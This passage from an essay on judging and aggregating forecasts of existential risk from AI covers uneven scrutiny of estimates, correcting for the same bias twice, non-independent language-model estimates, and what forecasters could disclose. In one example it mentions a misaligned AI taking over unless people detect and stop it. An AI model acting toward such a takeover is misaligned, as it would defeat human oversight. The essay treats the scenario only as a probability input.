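### Mistakes in correcting for bias

People are often quicker to notice biases in estimates they dislike. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why estimates may be too high, but in a footnote they call the reasons estimates may be too low "out of scope". They explain that people use high estimates to justify restrictions, so those estimates need more scrutiny. Applying uneven scrutiny is a poor way to reach an accurate estimate, though it may be fair when deciding who has to justify a policy. In the worked example, the log-odds average is 3.9% with only the downward correction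 and 6.2% with only the upward one.

Readers who are worried about AI can make the same mistake if they discount what company staff say because those staff own shares, but ignore safety researchers' need for grants. Readers on either side may avoid this by asking whether they would make the same correction if the group had given the opposite answer.

A reader can also correct for the same bias twice. Suppose someone lowers the safety researchers' estimate of 25% by 1 in log-odds because worried people tend to join the field, then by another 1 because safety researchers are more worried than other AI researchers. The tendency of worried people to join may explain that gap. Together, the two corrections reduce the estimate to 4.3%, below the AI researchers' own 5%. Correcting an estimate for a bias and then giving it less weight because of the same bias is a similar error.

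Another mistake is to treat estimates from people in one circle as independent. Language models are an extreme case. The middle 90% of the 241 models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* states that these answers "are not independent judgments" and probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Adding all 241 to a pool of human estimates might therefore count the same polls many times. The same problem arises, less severely, when colleagues defer to the same few forecasters.

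It is also a mistake to treat a person's motive for giving an estimate as proof that the estimate is wrong. Suppose a reader who starts at 5% hears an estimate of 25% from someone whose job depends on the danger being real. If the reader decides that this person would have said 25% whatever the evidence, the reader should stay at 5%. Dropping to 1% would mean treating the person's motive as evidence of safety. The reader would still need to address any argument the person gives.

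### What forecasters could publish

Forecasters could reduce many of these problems by publishing more than a number. They should at least state the exact outcome, the date and any conditions. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, respondents gave different dates for machines outperforming people at every task and for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that such differences in wording moved the median by more than 69 years.

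The Delphi study is a useful model. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years, and repeated the question for two scenarios, one of which assumed that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They also reported that 163 of the 826 people invited through two recruitment channels completed the survey, which helps readers judge how selective the sample was.

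A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Someone who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 20% are equally plausible has a median of 1% and a mean of 7%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that common scoring rules reward people for reporting the mean, although the median may be closer to what most people mean by a forecaster's "true belief". Publishing the whole range would avoid the confusion.

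Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their process and evidence. Readers need those explanations to adjust an estimate when they disagree with part of it. For example, Robins reaches 42.2% by multiplying the probabilities of a list of claims, and gives people a 30% chance of identifying a misaligned AI and stopping it from taking over. A reader who thinks 60% is more realistic can recalculate the estimate as about 24%.

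To help readers judge how independent an estimate is, forecasters could say what they believed before studying the subject, whom they defer to, and what they would estimate without considering other people's views. They could disclose their shares, grants and employer, and link to their past forecasts about AI. They could also name an event that would change their estimate and say by how much.

Forecasters could also say what action they think their estimate justifies, because people disagree about whether a given number is high or low. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for estimates about a thousand times lower.
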